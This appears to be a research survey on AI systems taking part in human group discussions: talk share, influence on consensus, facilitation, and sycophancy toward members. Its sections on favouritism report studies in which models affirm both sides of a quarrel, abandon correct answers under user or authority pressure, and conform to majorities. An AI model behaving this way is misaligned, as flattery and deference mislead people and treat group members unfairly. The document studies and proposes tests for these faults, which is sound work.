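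Two other measures, the Gini coefficient and entropy, each describe the whole group with one number. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between the shares of every pair of participants, divided by the number of participants. It is 0 when everyone speaks equally and approaches 1 in a large group where one participant does all the talking. In this group it is 1.3/5 = 0.26. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each participant's share. In this group it is 2.13 bits, the same as if 2^2.13, or 4.4, participants had spoken equally.

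Neither number shows who is doing most of the talking. If the AI took half of the turns and the four people shared the rest equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.30 and the entropy would be the same as for four equal speakers. Both figures are close to the earlier ones, although the AI's share has risen from 30 to 50 per cent. Researchers should therefore report the AI's share separately from the inequality among the people. They also need to count the human turns, because an AI can increase its share without anyone else saying less.

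To measure the AI's influence, researchers can ask members for their views before and after the discussion, then compare the change with that in similar groups without an AI. The comparison helps separate the AI's effect from that of members such as Chloe. Suppose the four people first rate the library at 6 out of 10 on average, the AI argues that it deserves a 2, and they end at 4. They have moved halfway towards the AI. If the groups without an AI drop from 6 to 5 just by talking, the AI accounts for only one point, or a quarter of the original gap.

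### How replies add up

An AI that replies to every human turn takes half of the turns in a group of any size. That is twice an equal share in a group with three humans and five times an equal share in a group with nine.

Counting turns also understates how much an AI says. Wang and colleagues report typical lengths for PITCH of 10 words for a human turn and 67 for an AI message. At those lengths, an AI that posts once every seven human turns writes 67 of every 137 words, or 49 per cent. The following table also shows the AI's share if its messages had only 20 words.

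| Human turns per AI message | AI's share of turns | Share of words, 67-word messages | Share of words, 20-word messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 63% | 33% |
| 7 | 13% | 49% | 22% |
| 27 | 4% | 20% | 7% |

In a group of four people and an AI, the AI would have to wait for about 27 human turns between long messages to keep an equal share of the words. A typical PITCH conversation had 52 turns, so the AI could send about two of them. These figures are rough because they assume every turn has the median length.

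People wrote the PITCH messages, with optional help from AI, so the messages' length can't be attributed only to language models. Models do tend to write at length, though. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the context from 199 moments when a human project manager had spoken, and had it respond. The managers' turns averaged 23.5 words and the model's averaged 38.5.

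The previous-speaker bias can then turn a group discussion into an exchange between one member and the AI. In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) found that in groups of five, the turn went back to whoever had spoken before the current speaker in 42 per cent of three-turn sequences, against 17 per cent expected by chance.

Suppose Ana asks Ben a question and he answers. If each of them has a 42 per cent chance of speaking next after the other, the chance that they also take the next four turns is 0.42⁴, or 3 per cent. If Ana asks an AI that always replies, only her two turns are uncertain, so the chance is 0.42², or 18 per cent. The others can still break in, but the longer the exchange lasts, the more the discussion is about Ana's question rather than theirs.

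### What talkative people do to a group

Participation in human groups is already unequal. Fay and colleagues cite research by Robert Bales and others showing that it falls steeply from the most talkative member to the least. In groups of ten or more, four or five people do most of the talking. Bales saw speaking time as power over the listeners, and it can also affect what they take away from a meeting.

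To test this, Fay and colleagues assigned 150 students to groups of five or ten. Each group discussed a case of plagiarism for about 20 minutes. Beforehand, each student ranked 13 issues by importance. Afterwards, they ranked the same issues according to what the group had said and agreed.

In the groups of five, students' later rankings were closest to those of the people they had exchanged the most turns with, and the most talkative member had no special influence. In the groups of ten, the most talkative member did have more influence, and exchanging turns made no difference. The analysis had to account for students' earlier rankings, because the most talkative students had agreed more with the others even before the discussion.

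Fay and colleagues suggest that people in small groups talk to one another, while people in large groups address everyone. Turns averaged 17 words in the groups of five and 22 in the large groups, and people interrupted turns more often in the groups of five. The 100 other students who listened to the recordings agreed more about what had happened in the large groups, which suggests that speakers there had made themselves clear to a wider audience.

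If the same holds for an AI, its influence will depend mainly on whom it talks with in a small meeting and on how much it says in a large one. But an AI's long, self-contained messages resemble the way people talk in large meetings, so they may influence everyone even in a group of five. The study didn't test this, since no AI took part. It also measured what people thought the group had agreed, which can differ from what they came to believe.

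The best-known evidence that equal speaking turns help a group comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). In the study, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the researchers called this general ability collective intelligence. Among the groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, those with more uneven turns scored lower on collective intelligence (r = −0.41).

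That correlation accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in scores, and it doesn't show that uneven turn-taking caused the lower scores. When Woolley and colleagues analysed turn-taking together with the proportion of women and the members' skill at reading emotions, only skill at reading emotions was statistically significant.

Woolley and colleagues have replicated their findings several times, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a study of pairs. But the review *g versus c* found that every independent attempt to reproduce the general ability had at least partly failed, while every attempt involving Woolley's team had succeeded.

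*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) tested turn-taking itself in 29 groups of students. Groups with more uneven turns did slightly better, but the correlation of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. With so few groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that excludes −0.41.

This is not enough to promise a team that speaking equally will improve its results. The stronger reason to worry about a talkative AI is still that Dev may lose his say in a decision that affects him.

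### Experiments with an AI in the group

An AI's messages can displace human ones. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three people decided in a live chat how to divide money among charities. Participants in each group exchanged 15 messages per round without an AI and about 10 to 14 with an AI facilitator, although the total number of messages, including the AI's, rose.

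The variance in the number of turns per person stayed about the same, but people's shares of the human turns may still have become less equal. For example, if three people take 2, 5 and 8 turns without the AI and 1, 4 and 7 with it, the variance is identical, but the quietest person's share falls from 13 to 8 per cent. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports that some other facilitators got the quietest member to contribute more.

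Slower discussions give everyone more chance to contribute. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students posted in nine discussion threads over four days. In the threads without an AI, 63 per cent of participants never received a reply, compared with 27 per cent in threads with an ordinary AI and 21 per cent in threads with AIs that played characters based on real Reddit users. Part of the difference may be the AIs' own replies, so it doesn't show that people answered each other more. Still, someone whose post gets an answer may be more willing to write another.

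An AI can change a discussion even when it talks no more than the researchers intend. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion. They did not tell participants that some groups included one or two AIs. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50 per cent chance of posting each time, which comes to roughly 12 messages per discussion. Some AIs were supportive and others contrarian.

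Raters who didn't know which groups had an AI scored discussions between two people and a supportive AI 0.59 standard deviations higher than discussions among three people. With a contrarian AI, the discussions were 0.86 standard deviations worse, and people felt less safe speaking up. The AIs usually made no difference to how much individuals improved at the task. However, when the task was to rank items for surviving in the cold, people improved more after a discussion with a contrarian AI than after an all-human one.

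The clearest case of an AI having more than an equal share of influence comes from a game in which nobody could talk more than anyone else. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that repeatedly paired participants at random to describe the same abstract shape. Each wrote a description, then saw their partner's description and how similar the two were. Over 40 rounds, the group developed a common way of describing the shape.

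When a third of the participants were AIs, they supplied 61 per cent of the words in the final descriptions but only roughly 36 per cent of the underlying ideas. When three-quarters were AIs, they supplied all of the ideas. Human groups described the shape with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by AIs used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

The AIs had this influence because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. Several copies of one model therefore resemble a faction that agreed on its position before the meeting. When only one participant in eight was an AI, the AIs tended to move towards the people, and the group agreed more strongly than it would have without them. That condition included only three AIs, so the direction of movement is uncertain, but the result is the more relevant one for an ordinary meeting with a single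 AI.

An AI can also give way more than the person it is talking to. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) had people discuss a contested topic with a chatbot that took the other side. Their opinions changed by 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than those of people who only read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot's stated position shifted much further towards theirs. These were one-to-one conversations, and in a group the AI would have to choose whom to agree with.

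People may misjudge an AI's influence. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, an AI agent with a seat at the virtual table contributed many more new ideas and facts than the two people did, and they mostly built on what it said. Yet they rated its influence on the final decision about the same whether it sat at the table, waited at the edge or stayed in a separate room. They also kept inviting it to speak when the conversation lulled and asking it to check conclusions they already agreed on.

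### The range of ideas

In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, people expressed a wider range of ideas when an AI took part, although a dominant AI might be expected to lead everyone to think alike. The average similarity between the participants' own posts was 0.40 without an AI and about 0.30 with one. There were only nine threads, so a few unusual discussions could have affected these figures.

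The AIs' own comments were less varied than people's. When Chakraborty and colleagues had AIs continue real Reddit discussions, the similarity between comments was 0.54 for ordinary AIs and 0.46 for those playing characters, compared with 0.23 for the original human comments. An AI with a narrow range of ideas can still prompt people to say things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, perhaps by answering a post nobody else had noticed.

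It seems to matter whether the AI supplies ideas or responds to them. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that refined their own ideas. Their metaphors as a whole became less varied when the AI supplied the ideas, but not when it only refined them. The participants worked separately, so the effect did not depend on anyone dominating a conversation. In a group, everyone would see the AI's first idea at once, which could narrow the range further.

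### When influence is earned

A well-informed member should often have more influence than the others, because equal influence would waste what that member knows. If only the AI has read the sign-up sheet and the hotels' prices, a decision that moves towards what it said may simply be better. Groups treat people the same way when they listen to an accountant about tax.

This argument supports letting the AI's facts count, but it gives little reason to let the AI talk more, because it can state a fact briefly. "The sign-up sheet lists 52 names" is six words. The argument also doesn't apply to the influence that Chen and colleagues observed. The AIs supplied most of the words, but they couldn't have known better than the people because an abstract shape has no correct description.

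One test of whether an AI has earned its influence or is dominating the group is whether the group would have moved as far if Dev had made the same point once, in a sentence. The number of sign-ups rules out a room for 40 no matter who mentions it. But if the group chooses a hotel because the AI gave it three paragraphs and the alternatives a line each, the AI has influenced the choice through the length of its message. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups the same facts while varying the message's length, its timing and whether it comes from a person or an AI.

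Earned influence is also limited to what the AI knows about. If it has been right about prices all afternoon, people may start to accept its opinion on whether the team would enjoy a quiz, even though Chloe has worked with the team for years. Members also need the chance to check a fact before they act on it. If the AI moves on to booking before Ben can open the sign-up sheet, the others are relying on its reputation, even if its number is right.

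### Limits on length, order and number

A **length limit** is the simplest remedy. If the AI posts once every seven human turns, cutting its messages from 67 words to 20 reduces its share of the words from 49 to 22 per cent. Short messages can still be useful. Oh and colleagues report that 18 of the 23 people who tried Jarvis, the meeting agent whose corrections have at most 25 words, rated its contributions as helpful. A short message may leave out the reasons people need to judge the AI's claim, but the AI can put these in a thread. A length limit also doesn't stop the AI from making up for short messages by posting more often.

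If the AI speaks last, people have time to form their own ideas, and the metaphor experiment suggests that this keeps the ideas varied. But the last speaker can have an advantage, particularly if the group decides before anyone has time to object. A fact such as the number of sign-ups may also come too late to be useful. The AI should therefore share facts when they become relevant, but save its suggestions until each member has had a chance to make one. The group should then have time to discuss the AI's suggestions.

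**Turn budgets** limit how often the AI speaks, but a badly chosen limit achieves little. Yan and colleagues allowed their AIs at most three messages in a row, which by itself would let one AI take three-quarters of all turns. Even an equal share of the turns can be too much if the AI's messages are long. An AI that posts one 67-word message for every four human turns has a fifth of the turns but 63 per cent of the words.

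A budget should therefore count words, and the AI shouldn't try to use it all. An equal share is a sensible maximum for a member that has nothing at stake in the decision. Urgent warnings need an exemption, or the AI could have no words left to warn Ana before she pays the deposit. Answers to direct questions should count, because otherwise Ana can fill the meeting with the AI's words by asking it questions. Once the AI reaches its limit, it can answer in a thread.

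None of these limits would have changed the result of the description game, where the AIs had no more turns than anyone else. Chen and colleagues reduced the AIs' influence by instructing them to adopt more of their partners' wording. The ratio of the AIs' share of the ideas to their share of the words fell by 43 per cent, and the group agreed about as strongly as before. Telling the AIs to stick to their own wording more than doubled the ratio and weakened the agreement. An AI in a meeting could likewise keep Dev's phrase "somewhere people can walk to" instead of replacing it with "accessibility considerations". Dev could then more easily recognise his own point and defend it.

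## Does an AI favour some members over others?

Suppose Dev misses a deadline and Ana, who leads the team, believes he did it on purpose. If she complains to a chatbot in private and it agrees with her, Dev never sees the answer. But if she complains in the team's group chat and an AI participant agrees with her, it accuses Dev in front of his colleagues.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing a person more than the facts and arguments warrant. When members of a group disagree, sycophancy towards one of them becomes favouritism, because the AI sides against another member and gives the favoured one something close to a second vote.

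*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like Ana's to separate sycophancy from sympathy in one-to-one chats. A good reply acknowledges her frustration but points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The AI should change its view if she shows it a message in which Dev admits it, but not because she repeats the accusation or mentions her seniority. The same reply would work in the group chat, where it is also fair to Dev.

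### Telling both sides they are right

Most of the evidence on sycophancy comes from chats with one user. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines moral sycophancy as affirming the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. The study used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's consensus had cleared every poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and 11 models gave a one-word verdict on each version.

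In 48 per cent of pairs, the models found neither party at fault. For example, GPT-4o sided both with someone who refused to help their mother after she told them "you know nothing" and with the mother.

*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a follow-up by Alexis Wang, found that 52 per cent of the rewritten posts had lost important details, so a model that clears both parties may be responding to two different stories. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, which still left a substantial problem. The test also can't fully separate siding with whoever is asking from being lenient with everyone, because a lenient model would clear both parties too.

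Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of the pairs on four newer models, using both the interface that developers build on and the ordinary chat websites. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

| Model | Developer interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
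| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The gaps may come from the instructions that the companies give the models on their websites, but the study can't confirm this. An assistant for group chats is a different product with its own instructions, so neither column predicts how it would behave.

These rates also may not carry over for a more basic reason, which is that both sides in a group see the same answer, so the AI can't privately clear each of them. It has to take a side, find fault with both, or say something vague like "you both have a point". Models are often vague. Cheng and colleagues found that they avoided direct guidance in 84 per cent of answers to open-ended requests for advice, against 21 per cent for people. If Dev has proof that he was ill on the day of the deadline, a vague answer favours the other side.

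An audience could also make an AI less sycophantic. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that people often flatter each other in front of bystanders, who may ridicule the flattery, whereas AI flattery usually has no witnesses. In a group, the AI also hears both accounts of a quarrel, which gives it better evidence than either half of an ELEPHANT pair provides. The AI model Grok already answers in public threads on the social network X, where other users see its replies (*Asking Grok*, 2026). Researchers could check how often it sides with whoever asked in these threads.

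### Whom it might favour

Favouritism may arise because developers train models on ratings from single users. A person asks a question, compares two answers and picks the better one. If the question is about a quarrel, the other party doesn't get to rate the answers. Yang and colleagues add that this training typically reduces people's preferences to one score, so the model doesn't learn that an answer can please one person and harm another.

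Human raters favour agreement less than this explanation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three sets of human ratings. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the others were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and agreement was often appropriate where the gap was largest. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in a dataset of votes by ordinary users and slightly negative in one designed to capture diverse values. So who rates the answers, and how, seems to matter a great deal for cases like Ana's.

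The *last speaker* may benefit because, in a one-to-one chat, the latest message always comes from the person the model should satisfy. A model could continue to give the latest message priority in a group, and OpenAI's rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one would have the same effect. This mechanism is plausible, but the studies of single users can't show how strong it is.

The most insistent member supplies more of the text that the model reads. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may favour assertive wording or whoever appears most often, though they did not measure this separately. Models often give way to pressure in one-to-one tests. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026), five open models first rejected a false premise, then gave in during 25 to 58 per cent of conversations in which the user kept asserting it.

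Sounding sure doesn't always win an AI's agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices such as a cat's name. Ending a statement with "maybe?" drew more agreement than ending it with "right?" in 103 of them, by 27 points on average. But when users said they had chosen an option and then asked whether it was the better one, agreement was 24 points higher than when they only asked the question. If the same holds in groups, which member an AI sides with may depend on how each phrases their messages.

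An AI may favour the *most senior* member because models learn from text in which experts and officials are often right. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, law and medicine, along with an answer that someone had endorsed. As the endorser's stated expertise rose, the models became more likely to accept a wrong answer and more confident in it. The study varied expertise, not rank, but a model could easily treat a director's title as a sign of knowledge.

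The *majority* deserves some weight, since people who agree are often right. But in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people followed a unanimous group into an obvious error on about 32 per cent of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses this figure as its benchmark for AI models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked models the same question many times, with and without a made-up consensus, and confirmed that frontier models conform too.

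The size of a majority affects how often an AI goes along with it. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B went along with six other AI agents in 69.9 per cent of cases but with three in only 32.6 per cent. Some of the agents' answers were correct, so going along wasn't always a mistake. A single dissenter doesn't reliably reduce conformity. Qwen2 72B conformed more often when one of the six disagreed with the rest.

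An AI should give a majority more weight if its members reached their views independently. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are each right 70 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question, and the AI starts undecided. If all three checked for themselves and agree, the odds that they are right are 7³ to 3³, or about 93 per cent. If Ben and Chloe are just repeating Ana, the probability is still 70 per cent. An AI that only counts how many members agree will be too confident in the second case.

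An AI may favour the *person who invited or pays for it* because it often has that person's instructions, notes and past conversations. The company that sells it also has a commercial reason to keep that customer happy. In one-to-one tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, putting a user's profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. In a group, an AI that has a profile of Ana and nothing about Dev could favour her even if nobody told it to.

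### The speaker-swap test

Favouritism is hard to spot in a single meeting, since the AI may agree with a member because she is right. A speaker-swap test changes only who makes a claim and measures the difference in how often the AI agrees.

Suppose researchers write 200 short group chats, each containing one disputed claim, such as "The library is ten minutes' walk from the station." Half of the claims are true. The AI sees each chat twice, in separate sessions. Ana, a director, makes the claim in one version, and Dev, a trainee, makes it in the other, in the same words and at the same point. The table shows invented results.

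| | AI agrees with Ana | AI agrees with Dev | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true claims | 95 | 85 | 10 points |
| 100 false claims | 55 | 25 | 30 points |
| All 200 claims | 150 | 110 | 20 points |

The AI agrees with Ana 75 per cent of the time and with Dev 55 per cent. With 200 chats, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about nine points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 chats, the margin would be about 29 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Because of this favouritism, the AI accepts more of Ana's mistakes than Dev's, and it rejects 15 of Dev's correct statements but only five of Ana's.

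Researchers can test for the other kinds of favouritism by changing one detail at a time: who speaks last, how often someone repeats a claim, how many members support it, or who invited the AI. They should also swap job titles between names, in case the AI is responding to "Ana" and not to "director". Comparing two speakers directly is safer than comparing each with a neutral question, because Parikh found that rewording the neutral question could change the apparent effect of "right?" from a 1-point drop to a 17-point drop.

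Kumar and Chopra ran a similar test, also with single users. They attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. Seven of the eight models abandoned between 45 and 88 per cent of their correct answers when the wrong one was attributed to the verified source, and the user had less effect on most of them.

Deference to users and deference to cited sources also seem partly separate inside the models. In three open models, removing an internal signal linked to sources reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the signal linked to users reduced it by at most 11. Training an AI to resist pushy members may therefore not stop it from deferring to a member who writes "the official guide says". A swap test for groups should vary the source a member cites as well as the member's name.

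### Allowing for expertise

An AI is sometimes right to treat speakers differently. If Ben has just phoned the library and Dev is guessing, the AI should give more weight to what Ben says. *BASIL* (2025), a method for assessing sycophancy, starts from the related problem that a model may change its answer because the user has given it real evidence.

Suppose the AI starts out 50 per cent confident that the library has a projector and has no other information. Ben is right about such things 90 per cent of the time and Dev 60 per cent. The AI should then be 90 per cent confident if Ben says there is a projector and 60 per cent confident if Dev does, so a gap of 30 points is warranted. If the AI's actual confidence is 95 per cent with Ben and 50 per cent with Dev, the gap is 45 points, and 15 of them are unexplained. Counting only whether the AI agrees could hide this, because an AI that accepts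 anything more likely than not should accept the claim from either of them.

Researchers rarely know how reliable each speaker is, but they can change the topic and see whether the AI still trusts the same person more. If Ben is an accountant, the AI may reasonably trust him more about tax. If it also trusts him more about whether the team would enjoy a quiz, it is responding to status. Researchers can also give the AI the evidence. If it can read a sign-up sheet with 52 names, it shouldn't matter who says that 52 people are coming.

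Even an AI that ranks its users by authority, as in *Harness-MU*, should pass that last check, because a user's rank doesn't change facts such as how many people a room holds, though it may decide which room the group books.

Members can also feel that an AI is taking sides when it agrees with everyone equally often, perhaps because it praises Ana and merely accepts what Dev says. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the studies it reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy. Anyone testing an AI in a group should ask each member separately whether it treated everyone fairly.

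Some recent experiments put several people in one conversation with an AI, but they mainly measure how the AI affects them. The main outcomes in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) were the disputants' emotions and joint gains. Joint gains don't reveal favouritism, because two people can both gain from a settlement that gives one of them far more.

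### Arguing for the minority

Some designers have built AIs that deliberately side with whoever is outnumbered. In 2024, Chiang and others had a language model play devil's advocate in group decisions, arguing against a prevailing view to test it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tried such an agent in groups with unequal power. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee and Kim (2025) proposed that a dissenting member could also message the AI privately and have it present the objection as its own.

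*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random. The roles led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a more ambitious one, for example when choosing a team leader. In one version, the AI challenged the emerging consensus every eight turns, usually with a question. In the other, it also reworded the junior's private messages and posted them as its own, so the seniors couldn't tell which points came from the junior. The table shows the juniors' average ratings.

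| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own counterarguments, though they felt no safer. One junior said it helped not to be the only person who disagreed. Having the AI relay juniors' messages anonymously backfired, apparently because they watched the seniors dismiss their points. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The study had only 24 juniors, who played the role for a short time, so it may understate the value of anonymity to someone who could lose a real promotion by speaking up.

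The AI did little to change the decisions, which matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time. The assigned roles had produced the disagreement and neither option was correct, so this doesn't show that the groups decided badly. Counterarguments don't always improve the atmosphere. Yan and colleagues' contrarian AIs made people feel less safe speaking up. Lee and colleagues' AI mostly asked questions and spoke at regular intervals, which may explain part of the difference.

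An AI that supports the minority may correct a bias or add one, depending on why the minority is losing. If Dev has a good argument and his colleagues ignore it because he is a trainee, an AI that makes them answer it corrects a bias. If they have already answered it well and the AI keeps arguing for him, the AI is favouring him because he is outnumbered.

A version of the speaker-swap test can show whether the number of members who hold a view affects an AI's answer. Suppose three members support a library and one supports a hotel, and then the numbers reverse while the arguments stay the same. A conforming AI might support the library 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, and a devil's advocate might do the reverse. Both change their answers by 30 percentage points because of the number of supporters, but in opposite directions. The devil's advocate's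 bias is useful only if it offsets the group's tendency to dismiss the minority, and an AI with a fixed rule to oppose the majority will do so whether or not the group has that tendency.

Relaying Dev's messages as the AI's own can also make one objection look like two, if Dev raises it himself as well.

A fairer rule would be for the AI to raise the strongest unanswered argument, whoever it helps, and to tell the group that this is part of its job. It should stop once somebody has answered the argument. For example, if 52 people have signed up and one member still wants a room for 40, the AI doesn't have to argue for the smaller room just because that member is alone.

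## What happens when an AI chairs or mediates the discussion?

An AI that chairs a discussion has powers that an ordinary member lacks. If the four people planning the training day make the AI their facilitator, it may say "Dev, then Chloe", tell Ana that her time is up, or announce that the group has settled the date. The same remarks would be presumptuous from an AI member. In return, the group expects a facilitator not to argue for an outcome. A facilitator can help a proposal just by calling on its supporters, so people accept this power more readily from someone who isn't promoting a proposal.

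A facilitator can take neutrality too far. Suppose a group is choosing a venue, and the AI knows that the library is too small for everyone who has signed up. If it says nothing for fear of taking sides, the group may book the library anyway. The AI can ask whether anyone has checked the numbers, state them if nobody has, and go back to chairing, but it shouldn't recommend another venue.

### The facilitator's tasks

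An AI that chairs a discussion has to track who has spoken, who is waiting and whom the last question was for. Naming the next speaker takes the turn away from everyone else, so a mistake does more damage than a badly timed remark. If Ana has just asked Ben about the budget and the AI calls on Chloe, Ana's question is lost. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own rules for facilitating, based on transcripts of real discussions and the participants' comments on them. The model's 53 rules include staying silent during rapid exchanges and when one member has just asked another a question.

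**Calling on quiet members.** An AI can count turns, but it can't tell from the count why Dev is quiet. He may agree with the others, or he may not want to contradict a director. Saying "Dev, we haven't heard from you" points out his silence to everyone and obliges him to give an opinion on the spot. If he agrees with the last speaker to avoid this, the group may count that as support. A factual question like "Dev, how many people came last year?" is easier to answer. The model's rules also favour asking one person one focused question. Alternatively, the AI can prompt him privately, which worked best in the bake-sale study by Do and colleagues. *Can You Say This for Me?* describes a less direct method, in which virtual classmates in a lecture hall offer partial answers to give real students an opening.

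An AI that keeps time watches the clock and the agenda, and warns the group or moves it on. It can't easily tell whether a long discussion is going in circles or is about to produce a decision. In the first GUIDE experiment, the facilitators followed instructions written by the researchers, and some participants found these facilitators rushed and pushy. The model's own rules called for more patience but left out the ten-minute limit, and a group that doesn't know its time is running out may never decide.

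**Summarising and closing.** The AI listens for proposals, objections and signs of agreement, then states what the group has decided. It may mistake someone's silence for consent, and what it leaves out of the summary can affect the decision. It can also waste time by asking people to confirm what they have already agreed. The model's rules prohibited this, but it then sometimes accepted a quick agreement it should have questioned. Its most successful rules dealt with people leaving. If Chloe agrees to pay for half the food and then drops out of the call, the facilitator should point out that the plan depended on her and help the others make a new one.

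### What facilitation changes in live groups

Kim and others proposed early moderator chatbots to help people deliberate in group chats, which are fast and unthreaded, with uneven participation (Agarwal, 2024, *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups*). *GroupGPT* (2026) credits a later system, MUCA, with first defining a group chatbot's job as three choices: what to say, when to respond and whom to answer.

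Researchers at Stanford automated the moderator in deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people learn about an issue, discuss it in small groups and then answer the poll again. The moderator mainly manages the discussion and makes sure everyone has a chance to speak. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants rated automated discussions as highly as those with human moderators on several points, such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments. These ratings are participants' impressions and don't show whether the arguments were good.

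Later experiments also measured what groups said and decided. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member held only some of the relevant facts, so the best choice became clear only if the group pooled them. Some groups had no facilitator, some received a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human facilitator or GPT-4o. The AI got groups to share more information by getting the least engaged members to contribute more. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly changed which city the groups chose, apparently because the groups still hadn't shared enough.

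A newer experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), did find better decisions. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) reached the correct decision, compared with 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with each of two AI facilitators. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large. Together, the two experiments suggest that a facilitator can improve a decision if it gets enough of the missing information into the discussion, and that more even participation alone may not be enough.

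Facilitation affects how people feel about a discussion more reliably than it affects whether they agree. In the two charity studies in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (879 participants in total), AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. In their review of this research, Liu and colleagues describe an "illusion of inclusion", where people like the facilitated discussion better even though participation is no more equal. A group's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that its quiet members had more of a say.

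People may also be happier with a facilitator that says less. Wang and colleagues, citing Yeo and others (2026), note that an AI's interjections can disrupt a group conversation. When Liu, Kuo and colleagues tried the model's own rules on 154 new groups of three, the facilitator took 25 per cent fewer turns and used 29 per cent fewer words than the earlier facilitators. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and people felt slightly more comfortable speaking.

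The groups' results all got worse, though not by a statistically significant amount. For example, the share of negotiations that ended in a valid division of the money fell from 84.6 to 76.8 per cent. That could be chance, or restraint could have made the results worse and the study was too small to confirm it. The two sets of groups also took part at different times, without random assignment. Every group had a facilitator, so the comparison can't show whether any of them would have done better without one.

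### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine avoids the problems of live turn-taking because the members never talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it a "caucus mediator", meaning one that consults each person privately before proposing something they might all accept. They tested it in Britain, mostly with groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works as follows:

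1. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. It learned to do this from the rankings of earlier participants.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members rank several of these winners themselves, and the same rule selects one.
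6. Each member privately criticises the selected statement. The system then drafts new versions, and the members vote again.

The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 lets the system choose from far more drafts than people would want to read. The system produces 16 drafts, keeps one, and repeats this until it has four for the members to rank (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*).

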